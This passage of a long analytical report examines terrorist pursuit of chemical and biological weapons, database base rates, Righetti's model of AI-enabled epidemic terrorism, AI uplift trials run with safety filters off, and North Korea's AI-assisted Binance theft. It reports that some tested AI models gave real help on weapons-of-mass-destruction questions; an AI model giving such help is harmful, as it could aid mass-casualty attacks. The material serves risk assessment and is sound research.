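Binder's figures come from a database of plots and attacks at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Righetti used a 2024 version, which contained 581 attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Of these, 263 (45 per cent) succeeded. Only 26 of the 130 attempts involving biological agents (20 per cent) succeeded, compared with 53 per cent of the rest.

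According to War on the Rocks, the database classifies events by how far the plotters got: planning or trying to acquire an agent, possessing it, or using it. Success here therefore does not require mass casualties. A person who spreads a small amount of an industrial chemical reaches the same stage as Aum did in Tokyo.

Binder reports on a slightly later version with 593 events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks.

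| Motive | Events | Attacks or attempted attacks | Share of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 35% |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 | 44% |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 61% |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 | 68% |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% |
| Animal rights | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Other or unknown | 128 | 71 | 55% |

The anti-abortion cases were probably attempts to close clinics rather than to kill large numbers of people, so the total is weak evidence of how many people want to cause mass death. Chemicals were used in 83.5 per cent of the attacks. Biological agents were used in 9.9 per cent, or 28 attacks in 35 years. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, which cannot spread from person to person.

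At least 43 per cent of the attacks took place in or near an active insurgency. Binder argues that researchers have wrongly treated insurgents as terrorists. An insurgent army may use chlorine to drive soldiers out of a position without wanting to kill civilians.

Other databases give very different totals because they use different definitions. The Global Terrorism Database includes only attacks and attempted attacks. According to Ackerman and colleagues, 38 of its more than 200,000 events between 1970 and 2019, or about 0.02 per cent, involved biological weapons. An earlier START database, which also covered plots and attempts to acquire agents, listed 107 bioterrorist incidents by 2017.

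All these databases probably miss many failures. START uses only public sources, and a person who reads about a poison for a month and then gives up usually leaves no public trace. American police forces do not have to report every ideological plot they stop, and may prefer to keep some secret. Righetti found about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, but some experts felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. The START database also lists more events in the United States than in any other country, but this may only be because American courts publish more.

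When failures go unrecorded, attackers look more competent than they are. If there were two unrecorded failures for every recorded one, the success rate in Righetti's data would fall from 45 per cent to about 22 per cent. Researchers have also paid little attention to plots that police stopped, which *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* describes as unexamined after more than two decades of research on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

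### Why most terrorists do not want mass death

Terrorists usually want something from the people who survive, such as attention, political concessions or new recruits. The analyst Brian Jenkins wrote that terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* recounts that he later revised this to say they wanted both. In this later view, "new terrorists" wanted to punish their enemies and no longer needed public sympathy. The September 2001 attacks fit that description, but someone who wants to kill thousands of enemies may still not want to start an epidemic.

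A contagious disease would also infect the attackers' own supporters. Ackerman and colleagues point out that attackers could not predict which communities it would reach, and that a government sponsoring the attack would have to worry about infections at home. This risk seems to have influenced even very violent groups. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which are not contagious.

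COVID-19 showed every terrorist group how much harm a contagious disease can do. Ackerman and colleagues predicted in 2022 that this would attract a few groups with extreme aims to biological weapons and discourage most others. According to research that Righetti cites, the pandemic did not seem to make al-Qaeda or Islamic State think more about them.

Terrorists also prefer methods that they can easily obtain and expect to work. The table compares some well-known attacks.

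| Attack | Main weapon or method | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Beslan school, 2004 | Hostage-taking | 333 |
| Madrid trains, 2004 | Bombs | 193 |
| Mumbai, 2008 | Bombs and guns | 175 |
| Paris, 2015 | Bombs and guns | 130 |
| London transport, 2005 | Bombs | 56 |
| Orlando nightclub, 2016 | Guns | 49 |
| New Orleans, 2025 | Truck | 14 |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Sarin | 12–14 |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Anthrax | 5 |

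Bergen contrasts the Orlando shooting with the anthrax letters. Omar Mateen, the Orlando attacker, had no training from a terrorist group and killed 49 people. Ivins was one of the leading biological weapons researchers in the United States, and the letters killed five. The letters may have killed fewer people partly because they were not meant to kill as many as possible. But an attacker who wants to be fairly sure of killing dozens has little reason to spend years learning biology.

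The lack of a precedent may also deter attackers. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the September 2001 attacks because of its scale and complexity, according to the official inquiry that Righetti cites. They went ahead anyway, so a determined group can still choose a new and difficult method.

### Who does want indiscriminate killing

The argument from reliability does not apply to someone who wants to kill millions of people, because a gun cannot do that. RISE, a small environmentalist group in 1970s Chicago, sought biological weapons because it wanted to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with people who shared its beliefs.

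Ackerman and colleagues expect the strongest interest in advanced biological weapons to come from apocalyptic cults such as Aum. They also name some radical environmentalists and some far-right accelerationists, who want to hasten society's collapse. Righetti adds anti-natalists, who think it is wrong to bring people into existence. Most people who hold such beliefs never attack anyone.

Some Islamist extremists also accept enormous death tolls. In 2003 the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd issued a religious ruling that permitted killing millions of people with unconventional weapons, including in places where many Muslims live. Harmouch (2025) finds that al-Qaeda still says in its recent publications that it is determined to acquire weapons of mass destruction, nearly three decades after it first showed an interest. It sees them partly as a way for a weaker side to match the West.

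People acting alone may be more willing to kill indiscriminately because they have fewer allies to protect. Some are motivated by a personal grudge or a delusion rather than an ideology. Such motives appear in about 17 per cent of the bioterrorism incidents in START's earlier database, but these attackers mostly target particular people.

Groups that want to cause mass casualties and have the means to try are extremely rare. The clearest example is Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, scientists and years to prepare.

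### How terrorists respond to costs

Terrorists who are not seeking profit still have limited money, time and people. If one kind of attack becomes harder, they can give up or try another kind. In *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990) argued that rational terrorists will switch to other methods when one becomes harder or more expensive.

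Economists could test this after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. The economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years, but his study could not show whether the would-be hijackers had stopped attacking or had switched to other kinds of attack.

Enders and Sandler (1993) studied several kinds of attack together, using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of all kinds, and tested whether those numbers shifted when a new policy began. This approach can show a fall in hijackings followed by a rise in kidnappings that a study of hijackings alone would miss.

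Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one, so the total number of incidents did not change. Similarly, the US National Science Foundation quotes Sandler's finding that stronger defences at American embassies reduced attacks on the buildings but increased assassinations of officials and soldiers outside them.

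Enders and Sandler also found that some kinds of attack are complements rather than substitutes, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together. A group might, for example, use ransom from a kidnapping to pay for bombings, so making kidnapping harder could reduce both.

These results come from an era when many terrorists took hostages to bargain with, and kidnapping serves that purpose about as well as hijacking. Mass-casualty attackers may see weapons as less interchangeable. The study also covers a method that became harder to use, whereas AI could make one easier. People who had already decided to attack switched from hijacking to kidnapping, but that is little evidence about whether an easier weapon would persuade other people to start attacking.

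There is some direct evidence that plotters switch between unconventional and conventional weapons. Binder found 32 plots that the plotters themselves had abandoned, 12 of which led to a conventional plot. In 2016 a British couple planned to use ricin and then turned to a bomb. In 2017 a Sydney group directed by Islamic State dropped plans for a chemical attack and tried to put a bomb on an aircraft. When that failed, the group returned to a chemical plan, which the authorities stopped.

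If governments make chemical weapons harder to obtain, some plotters may switch to bombs, which are more likely to work. Binder notes that a government confident of catching such plotters in time might decide it was safer to let them keep pursuing chemical weapons.

### Choosing a weapon and choosing to attack

A criminal considering ransomware weighs the likely takings against the cost, while a terrorist who has already decided to kill people compares one weapon with another. Both respond to costs, but lower costs affect the number of attacks differently for each.

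Suppose a terrorist ranks weapons by this formula:

expected value per month = chance of success × value of success ÷ months of work

The value is whatever a successful attack is worth to the attacker, in arbitrary units. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Months of work | Chance of success | Value of success | Expected value per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | 1 | 80% | 10 | 8 |
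| Biological attack | 12 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Half the work and twice the chance | 6 | 2% | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| Much less work and a much better chance | 3 | 20% | 1,000 | 67 |

In the third row, the biological attack becomes four times as attractive, but this terrorist still chooses the conventional attack because it is better. In the last row, the terrorist switches to the biological attack. If biological attacks gradually become easier, there could therefore be no change in terrorists' choices for years and then a sudden change that analysts would not have predicted from past attacks.

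The result depends on what the terrorist values. A group that wants to protect its own supporters could see an epidemic as harmful to its aims, in which case no improvement in the odds of success would make it attractive. A terrorist who dislikes risk would also need much better odds before switching.

If a tool instead halves the work for every kind of attack, the values for conventional and biological attacks both double and their ranking stays the same. The same tool would make many more ransomware attacks profitable, because ransomware does not have to become easier relative to other attacks. AI does seem to help with conventional attacks. Bergen reports that Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives.

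The number of biological attacks attempted is then:

biological attacks = people determined to attack × share who choose a biological weapon

Cheaper biological weapons can raise the share of attackers who choose them, but they raise the number of determined attackers only if some people have a latent intent to cause mass death. Almost everyone can use more money, so a profitable crime can attract people who had never considered it, but an easier weapon offers nothing to people who don't want to kill anyone. Even without latent intent, a group with a fixed budget could carry out more attacks if each cost less.

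### Too few people, or too difficult

The record could be so short because few people want to carry out such attacks or because the attacks are difficult. If difficulty were the main reason, attempts should have become more common as biology became easier. Righetti notes that some laboratory methods have become simpler since the 1980s and 1990s. But Binder finds that ideological events of all kinds have generally declined since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten.

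This is evidence that intent is rare, but it isn't very strong, because police and intelligence agencies worked harder to stop such plots after 2001. Simpler methods may also make little difference to most plotters. They can make a task much easier for a trained virologist while leaving it impossible for everybody else, and Binder finds that plotters generally lack chemical or biological skills.

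The behaviour of people who already have the skills is a better test, because difficulty should deter them less. Sophisticated biological plots are extremely rare, and Binder finds them only among criminals with inside access to laboratories. Technically trained terrorists usually choose conventional weapons. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 people involved in five major jihadist attacks, and more than a quarter had scientific or technical degrees. The attackers used bombs and hijacked aircraft. But engineering was their most common subject, and an engineer would find a bomb much easier to make than a virus.

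Failed attempts support the other view. Aum wanted to kill on a huge scale and fell far short, despite its money and scientists. Al-Qaeda has been interested in these weapons for decades but has not carried out a successful large attack with them. In the abandoned plots, people began pursuing such weapons and then stopped. Binder suspects that other conventional attackers also considered a chemical or biological weapon first, without anyone finding out.

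However, most of this interest was in chemicals, toxins and anthrax. Al-Qaeda's wish for an anthrax weapon is not evidence that it would start an epidemic if it could. Poisonings and chemical attacks are difficult to carry out, which has probably prevented a fair number of them. Only a few known groups, such as RISE, clearly wanted to start an epidemic, so the rarity of that intent explains more of the absence of such attacks. This conclusion is firmer for organisations, which publish their aims and have supporters to protect, than for individuals, who may tell nobody what they intend.

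Past predictions give reason not to assume that interest in these weapons will soon lead to an attack. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, after Aum's Tokyo attack, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. The review examines why this had not happened about 25 years after Aum was active.

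Thirty years without such an attack does not show that the risk is very low. If attacks occur independently at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*), where *r* is the average number per year. At an average of one attack a decade, the chance of a 30-year gap would be only 5 per cent, so the true rate was probably lower than that. At one every 50 years, the chance would be 55 per cent, and at one every 1,000 years it would be 97 per cent. A 30-year gap would therefore be unsurprising at either of the last two rates, although one is 20 times the other. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, so it cannot be used to predict future attacks if the rate depends on how difficult the weapons are to make and use.

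Studying why plotters chose or dropped a weapon would be more informative than waiting for more attacks. Binder recommends more of this research and says that interviews with current and former prisoners could improve the data considerably. But the interviews would be expensive and raise difficult ethical questions, and START has not conducted them.

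## How AI could change the number of biological and chemical attacks

The historical record is consistent with very different levels of risk, so analysts studying how AI might change that risk have to estimate each part of an attack separately. Righetti does this for "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", in which one to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation make a virus that spreads from person to person and kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

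That definition leaves out anthrax, toxins, chemical weapons and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, so the results cover only part of the biological risk from AI. Righetti chose individuals partly because they are among the least capable attackers today, so AI could increase their capabilities the most.

### Six factors and three groups of people

Righetti multiplies six factors:

expected yearly deaths = people with the means × share able to make a virus × share who overcome practical obstacles × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

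The people with the means are those who could afford the equipment. Righetti estimated how many there are by scaling American degree statistics up to the world, and divided them into three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("graduates" below), and everyone else.

Experts disagreed sharply about how many of these people could make a virus. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed using online courses. Righetti drew on earlier estimates, error rates in other technical work, and a survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

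The practical obstacles include getting materials, setting up a laboratory and avoiding the police. Lone terrorists are often bad at these things. But the few who can make a virus are probably more capable and determined than the rest, so Righetti gave them better odds than an average plotter would have.

| | Biology PhDs | Graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
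| Share able to make a virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People able to do both | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected attempts by able people, per century | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The last row adds up to 0.87 attempts a century, or one every 115 years. Righetti gives each attempt a 20 per cent chance of starting an epidemic, mainly because nobody knows whether the viruses scientists have described would spread well among people. The chance of an epidemic is then about 0.17 per cent a year. Righetti used the record of natural epidemics to estimate an average of 2.5 million deaths.

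### Where the attempt rates come from

The attempt rate is the share of people who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to cause an epidemic. Nobody can observe it directly, so Righetti estimated it in four ways.

| Evidence | Attempts per million people a year | Righetti's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Past pursuits of biological weapons | About 0.01 (graduates) | Reasonable |
| Other rare violence | About 0.1 | Reasonable |
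| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Probably too low |
| Survey of experts and forecasters | 1 to 100 (PhDs), 0.01 to 100 (graduates) | Probably too high |

The estimate from past weapons cases starts with 13 recorded pursuits of biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. Righetti assumes half involved people with a degree. Dividing 6.5 cases by 21 million graduates over 30 years gives about one attempt per 100 million graduates a year. Some of these people may not have wanted an epidemic, but other attempts probably went unrecorded, and Righetti assumes the two errors roughly cancel out. Rose Hadshar reviewed case histories for the study and asked which attackers would have sought an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. She estimated about 2.5 such cases since 1970, which implies about one per 450 million graduates a year.

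Righetti also looked at rare but better-documented violence, such as mass shootings, serial murder and pilots deliberately crashing airliners. Attempts to cause an epidemic are probably less than a tenth as common as any of these. The closest match was plots to assassinate American presidents, of which there have been 32 since the Second World War. The main text gives the rate as about 0.1 per million people a year, but that looks like an arithmetic error. In an appendix, Righetti divides the same 32 plots by an average of 175 million adults over nearly 80 years and gets one plot per 400 million people a year, or 0.0025 per million.

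Righetti estimated the rate of attempts from beliefs by multiplying the number of people whose views might justify an epidemic by the share of people with other extreme views who turn to violence. About 450,000 Americans may hold such apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmentalist beliefs. That figure comes partly from the sizes of online forums, where some members are joking and almost none of the others would hurt anyone. The result is about one attempt every ten years in the United States. Righetti treats it as a minimum because many attackers have personal motives and no ideology.

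The typical survey answers implied one attempt a year for every 100,000 PhDs and one for every 10 million graduates. With 150,000 PhDs in the world, one or two would make an attempt each year. Two respondents answered one in 1,000, which for PhDs would mean 150 attempts a year. Righetti suspects that some respondents misunderstood the question.

Righetti's final rates are judgements, and each could be about ten times too high or too low. Evidence in the appendix suggests that the rates for graduates and everyone else are too high. Combining the evidence from incidents and beliefs gives an average of one attempt per billion people a year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The main model's rate for graduates is one in 33 million, which is above that range.

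If the rates hold for everyone in each group, including people who could not succeed, 2.6 people a year make a serious attempt to cause an epidemic. Binder's database contains 28 biological attacks or attempted attacks in 35 years, and few of those attackers wanted an epidemic. Unrecorded failures could explain part of the difference. A rate of one in a billion would mean an attempt every four or five years, which is easier to reconcile with the record.

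The rate for PhDs matters most today because they account for 70 per cent of the expected attempts by able people. Righetti sets it at ten times the rate for graduates, reasoning that PhDs know such weapons are possible and have a better chance of success. The main example is Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, but anthrax does not cause epidemics. Righetti also asked 11 outside reviewers for their own estimates. Several argued that technical education makes people less likely to become extremists, and others argued the opposite.

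### Separating ability from willingness

In Righetti's main scenario, AI systems pass two tests. A randomised trial finds that they raise by ten percentage points the share of graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. They also help people write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory.

Righetti then changes two of the six factors. The share able to make a virus rises from 1 to 11 per cent for graduates, from 20 to 40 per cent for PhDs and from 0.1 to 1 per cent for everyone else. The attempt rate doubles for everyone except PhDs, whose rate stays the same. Righetti leaves the share who overcome practical obstacles unchanged, expecting AI's help with planning to roughly cancel out the newcomers' lower natural ability.

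Changing the factors one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| | Attempts per century by able PhDs | By able graduates | By able people in the third group | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.17% |
| Greater ability | 1.21 | 2.18 | 0.66 | 0.81% |
| Greater ability and higher attempt rates | 1.21 | 4.36 | 1.32 | 1.38% |

Greater ability multiplies the risk by 4.7, and greater willingness multiplies it by a further 1.7. Most of the increase therefore comes from more people being able to carry out an attack, even if the tiny share of them who want to stays constant.

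The number of people able to carry out an attack grows faster than the risk, from about 152,000 to 1.4 million, because those who gain the ability are mostly graduates and people without a science degree. On Righetti's figures, both groups are much less likely than PhDs to try. The effect of willingness also depends on ability. If attempt rates doubled for the same two groups but ability stayed the same, the risk would rise only from 0.17 to 0.23 per cent.

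These figures differ slightly from Righetti's headline results of 0.15 per cent a year today and about 1 per cent in the scenario. Those come from a simulation that repeatedly draws each factor at random from its plausible range and takes the middle outcome, while the table multiplies single rounded values. Righetti's summary also labels the share who overcome practical obstacles as the share whom police or other problems would stop. That must be a mistake, because the detailed discussion gives PhDs the better chance of overcoming those obstacles. Taking the label literally would leave today's risk almost unchanged but raise the scenario's from 1.38 to 2.4 per cent.

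The middle outcome is also lower than the average, and expected harm depends on the average. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the scenario is 0.15 to about 13 per cent a year. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which stretches much further above the middle than below it, the average is about 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 0.35 per cent today.

Righetti's 11 reviewers, six specialists and five superforecasters, gave median estimates of 0.1 per cent today and 0.6 per cent in the scenario. They had read a draft containing Righetti's own figures, which may have biased their estimates towards his. Respondents to the larger survey had not seen those figures, and their estimates rose from 0.3 to about 2 per cent, although they may also have been counting laboratory accidents.

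The agreement between these medians only weakly supports the attempt rates, because nobody has good data on those rates. The result depends heavily on the rates for people without a biology PhD. If they were one in a billion, as in Righetti's appendix, and AI changed only ability, the yearly risk would slightly more than double, from 0.12 to 0.27 per cent, even though more than a million extra people could make a virus.

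AI might also help people discover more dangerous viruses. In another scenario, Righetti raises the chance that an attack starts an epidemic from 20 to 30 per cent and average deaths from 2.5 million to 10 million. The median estimate of expected deaths is then 52,000 a year, compared with 14,000 in the main scenario and 2,000 today. The number of attempts is the same in both scenarios.

### Whether easier weapons would bring out latent intent

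Righetti doubles the attempt rates on the assumption that some people have latent intent and would try an attack if their odds of success were better. Three of the reviewers also considered raising the rates, and at least one decided that doing so was too speculative.

The assumption is easier to judge as an elasticity, the percentage change in the attempt rate for a one per cent change in the chance of making a virus. In the scenario, graduates become 11 times as likely to succeed and twice as likely to try, an elasticity of about 0.3. The table shows what other elasticities would imply if they applied to all three groups.

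| Elasticity | Graduates' attempts per million a year | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no latent intent) | 0.03 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 6.6% |

Latent intent could therefore change the answer by a factor of eight. Righetti's own rates for the three groups hint at an elasticity above 0.3. PhDs are 20 times as likely as graduates to be able to make a virus, and Righetti thinks they are ten times as likely to try, which corresponds to an elasticity of nearly 0.8. But PhDs differ from graduates in other ways, such as knowing more about these weapons, so their better odds of success may explain only part of why they are more likely to try.

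Righetti suggests that future work should link success and willingness in a formal model. Such a model would have to use people's own estimates of their chance of success. A chatbot that made an incompetent person overconfident would lead to more attempts but no more epidemics, and an AI system that did help would not make anyone who hadn't heard of it more willing to try.

AI could also shorten the work. Righetti estimates that of the people who spend a month on an attack, 32 per cent would keep going for three months but only 8 per cent for a year. If AI cut the time needed from a year to three months, four times as many people would keep going long enough, even if nobody's intentions changed. In the survey, people who persist for at least a year account for 63 per cent of graduates' expected successes today. An AI system would therefore have to help novices succeed within three to six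 months to make a large difference, because most would give up after that.

Publicity and imitation could increase the number of attempted attacks even if attacks became no easier. News coverage of a dangerous virus might give someone already looking for a way to cause harm the idea of using one, and the novelty of such a weapon might attract people who want attention. Terrorism often comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and about half involved individuals with no connection to a group. Some studies have found that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of them. A single successful biological attack might therefore increase the rate of attempts far more than a gradual improvement in AI would.

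There are also good reasons to expect little change. The motives that lead most terrorists to avoid epidemics would not change just because viruses became easier to make, and simpler weapons would still be available. COVID-19 had no visible effect on al-Qaeda's or Islamic State's interest in biological weapons.

The COVID-19 evidence suggests that publicity alone does not change what established jihadist groups want. But the pandemic did not make a virus easier to build, so we can learn little from it about how people would respond to better odds. An elasticity near zero seems plausible for organisations, but there is almost no evidence either way for individuals, so a threat model should show results for several values.

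### What people can do with AI's help

Evidence about ability is better, because researchers can run experiments. Active Site's trial of 153 novices is the closest so far to the test in Righetti's scenario. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the trial, in which participants with minimal laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned them to use AI or only the internet. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

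Only about four or five people in each group completed the three core tasks. With numbers that small, chance could hide a true difference of about seven percentage points. An effect as large as the one in Righetti's scenario would probably have been visible, but a five-point gain could easily have gone unnoticed. In Righetti's model, a gain of that size would raise the share of graduates able to make a virus sixfold, from 1 to 6 per cent.

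The trial also differs from the one Righetti proposed, which would give science graduates three months and $100,000 to make a complete virus. The trial's participants had less time and needed no degree, so they may have gained less from AI than graduates would. But a real attacker would have to get past the AI's safety filters and hide from the police. The participants had no human guidance and could read online forums but not post questions, whereas an attacker might find someone to ask.

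Earlier studies tested planning but involved no laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four of them. RAND, an American research organisation, asked 45 people to plan a biological attack, and those with AI did not score significantly higher than those with only the internet. OpenAI found no statistically significant benefit from AI among 100 participants, half of them biology PhDs. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from one of its models but did not fully describe its methods. The fourth study had no comparison group. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not pose an immediate risk, and stressed that information is only one of the things an attacker needs.

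That conclusion applies to models that are now old. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts. One pointed out that the research shaping policy that year dated from 2024 and had tested models made in 2022. The experts broadly agreed that AI could help more people solve biological problems, but some cautioned that laboratory work still depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words.

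AI has improved a great deal since the novice trial. According to CTC Sentinel, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned in June 2026 that some AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. Good answers could help a novice find out why an experiment failed, which is one of the main difficulties Righetti's experts described. But participants in the trial also had models with extensive knowledge of biology, and most participants still did not finish the core tasks. Repeating the trial with current models and several hundred participants would be much more informative than testing the models' knowledge again.

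### Chemical weapons

Righetti's model does not apply to chemical weapons. Poisons do not reproduce, and attackers already use chemicals fairly often, so AI would add to attacks that already happen.

According to Binder's database, terrorists and insurgents have carried out or attempted about seven chemical attacks a year since 1990. All the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks in the database killed about 16 people a year. If AI doubled the number of chemical attacks and they were as deadly as in the past, at most about 16 more people would die each year. Righetti's main scenario adds 12,000 deaths a year. To match that, AI would have to cause more than 900 extra attacks a year as deadly as the one on the Tokyo subway. The greater danger is therefore that AI makes each chemical attack much more effective.

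There is little evidence on whether AI could change the number of biological and chemical attacks. In 2022, scientists at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used a drug-discovery AI model to search for toxic molecules, and it generated thousands of candidates within hours. But as the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin has pointed out, a list of molecules does not mean that anyone could make them or that they would be stable and effective. Drug companies produce similar lists and find that very few of the compounds are usable. Terrorists have also mostly struggled with well-known chemicals, such as chlorine and mustard agent, so new ones would not solve their main problems.

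An estimate for chemical weapons would need its own figures for how many people could make an effective quantity and spread it. The attempt rate could come from past attacks, since there have been enough to count. A trial like the one with biology novices would be harder to design for chemical weapons, because even partial success could be dangerous.

### How violent extremists have used AI

Juelich's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram are still the best evidence that terrorists have used AI to prepare attacks. She also found that Islamic State members had trained Boko Haram fighters in person to use AI. Organisations can therefore teach these skills to members who would not have learned them alone.

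None of this work involved biological or chemical weapons. Boko Haram was already making bombs and planning attacks without AI, so the interviews cannot show how much AI helped. They do show that a group with access to AI used it first to improve its existing methods. In July 2026 the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism reported that some AI models it tested gave real help with questions about weapons of mass destruction, so safeguards may not be the only reason the group used AI this way.

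Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian, cited in CTC Sentinel, describe terrorists as "often capable adopters" of technology but not pioneers. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, also cited there, argue that terrorists favour technologies that are easy to obtain and reliable. If they are right, most terrorist organisations will ignore AI-assisted biological weapons until someone shows that the weapons work, and may then adopt them quickly. Few attempts in the first years of capable AI would therefore be poor evidence that attempts will stay rare.

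People with more extreme aims may not wait for a demonstration. Righetti notes that people from some of the movements most likely to want an epidemic have already experimented with AI, and cites an anti-natalist's 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Even someone with those beliefs chose explosives, which fits the argument that simpler weapons will remain more attractive. But in 2025 AI could do little to help a novice make a virus, so the case does not show what a similar person would choose if AI could help more.

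## Attackers who do not fit the division

Some attackers have the aims of one group and the resources or effects of the other. Governments steal money, activists attack computers for no reward, poisoners demand ransoms, and ransomware gangs cause deaths in hospitals.

### States that steal

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. That is nearly eight times the known ransomware payments for 2025. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies it, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026).

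*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance replaced his computer and passwords, but the hackers had already learned what jobs he and his colleagues did. In September they offered a second engineer a job at a company that did not exist. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, they sent him a coding test that contained malware, and he opened it on his work computer.

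On 20 October the hackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to break into the machines of two wallet engineers, one of whom they had targeted in June. His machine held a digital key for installing software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used the key to run a script that made the wallets send them money.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. In his view, no other step needed an AI model. If he is right, Binance's own adoption of AI made the attack more likely to succeed, and a threat model that covers only attackers' use of AI would miss this risk.

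The hackers also laundered the money very quickly. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets. Tom Robinson, co-founder of the tracing company Elliptic, thinks this was probably ordinary automation supervised by humans, not an AI agent.

There is better evidence of AI use in North Korea's other schemes, such as getting its workers hired by foreign companies under false identities. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) cites the security company Pindrop as saying that North Koreans sent one in 47 of the job applications Pindrop's customers received in 2026, up from one in 343 a year earlier. Pindrop attributes the rise to cheap AI video and audio tools. But it sells software to detect fake applicants, and some of the rise could come from better detection.

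A rough calculation suggests that cost does not limit thefts like the one from Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that investigators and companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen money by 3 November. That left about $3.5 billion. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If those attacks were comparable, one in 58 succeeded, and the average attempt brought in $60 million before the launderers took their share. Fifty people working for five months at $10,000 a month each would cost $2.5 million, so halving the cost would barely change the profit.

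That average depends on one extraordinary success, but Greig reports that North Korea's average theft from cryptocurrency companies rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. That is also far more than an attack is likely to cost. The number of skilled hackers and the number of companies rich enough to rob probably limit these thefts more than money does.

North Korea's state hackers want money, as ransomware gangs do, but their own government will not arrest them and can pay their salaries through months without income. In the harm equation, state theft mainly raises the damage per success. Cheaper tools do not increase the number of states that steal as North Korea does, though they could let the same staff attempt more thefts.

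The amount stolen also understates the harm. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, wrote in a post quoted by Greig that North Korea uses stolen money to fund weapons of mass destruction. A profit-seeking attack can therefore pay for weapons that could kill huge numbers of people.

### People who attack computers for a cause

In June 2025 a group called Predatory Sparrow took about $90 million from Nobitex, an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange. It sent the money to addresses from which nobody could recover it, which a thief would have had no reason to do. The group opposes Iran's government, and many analysts link it to Israel.

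*Hacktivists* attack computers to promote a political cause. Many use denial-of-service attacks, which need little skill. NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group, gives volunteers software for such attacks and pays some of them in cryptocurrency. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2025 that the group had more than 4,000 supporters.

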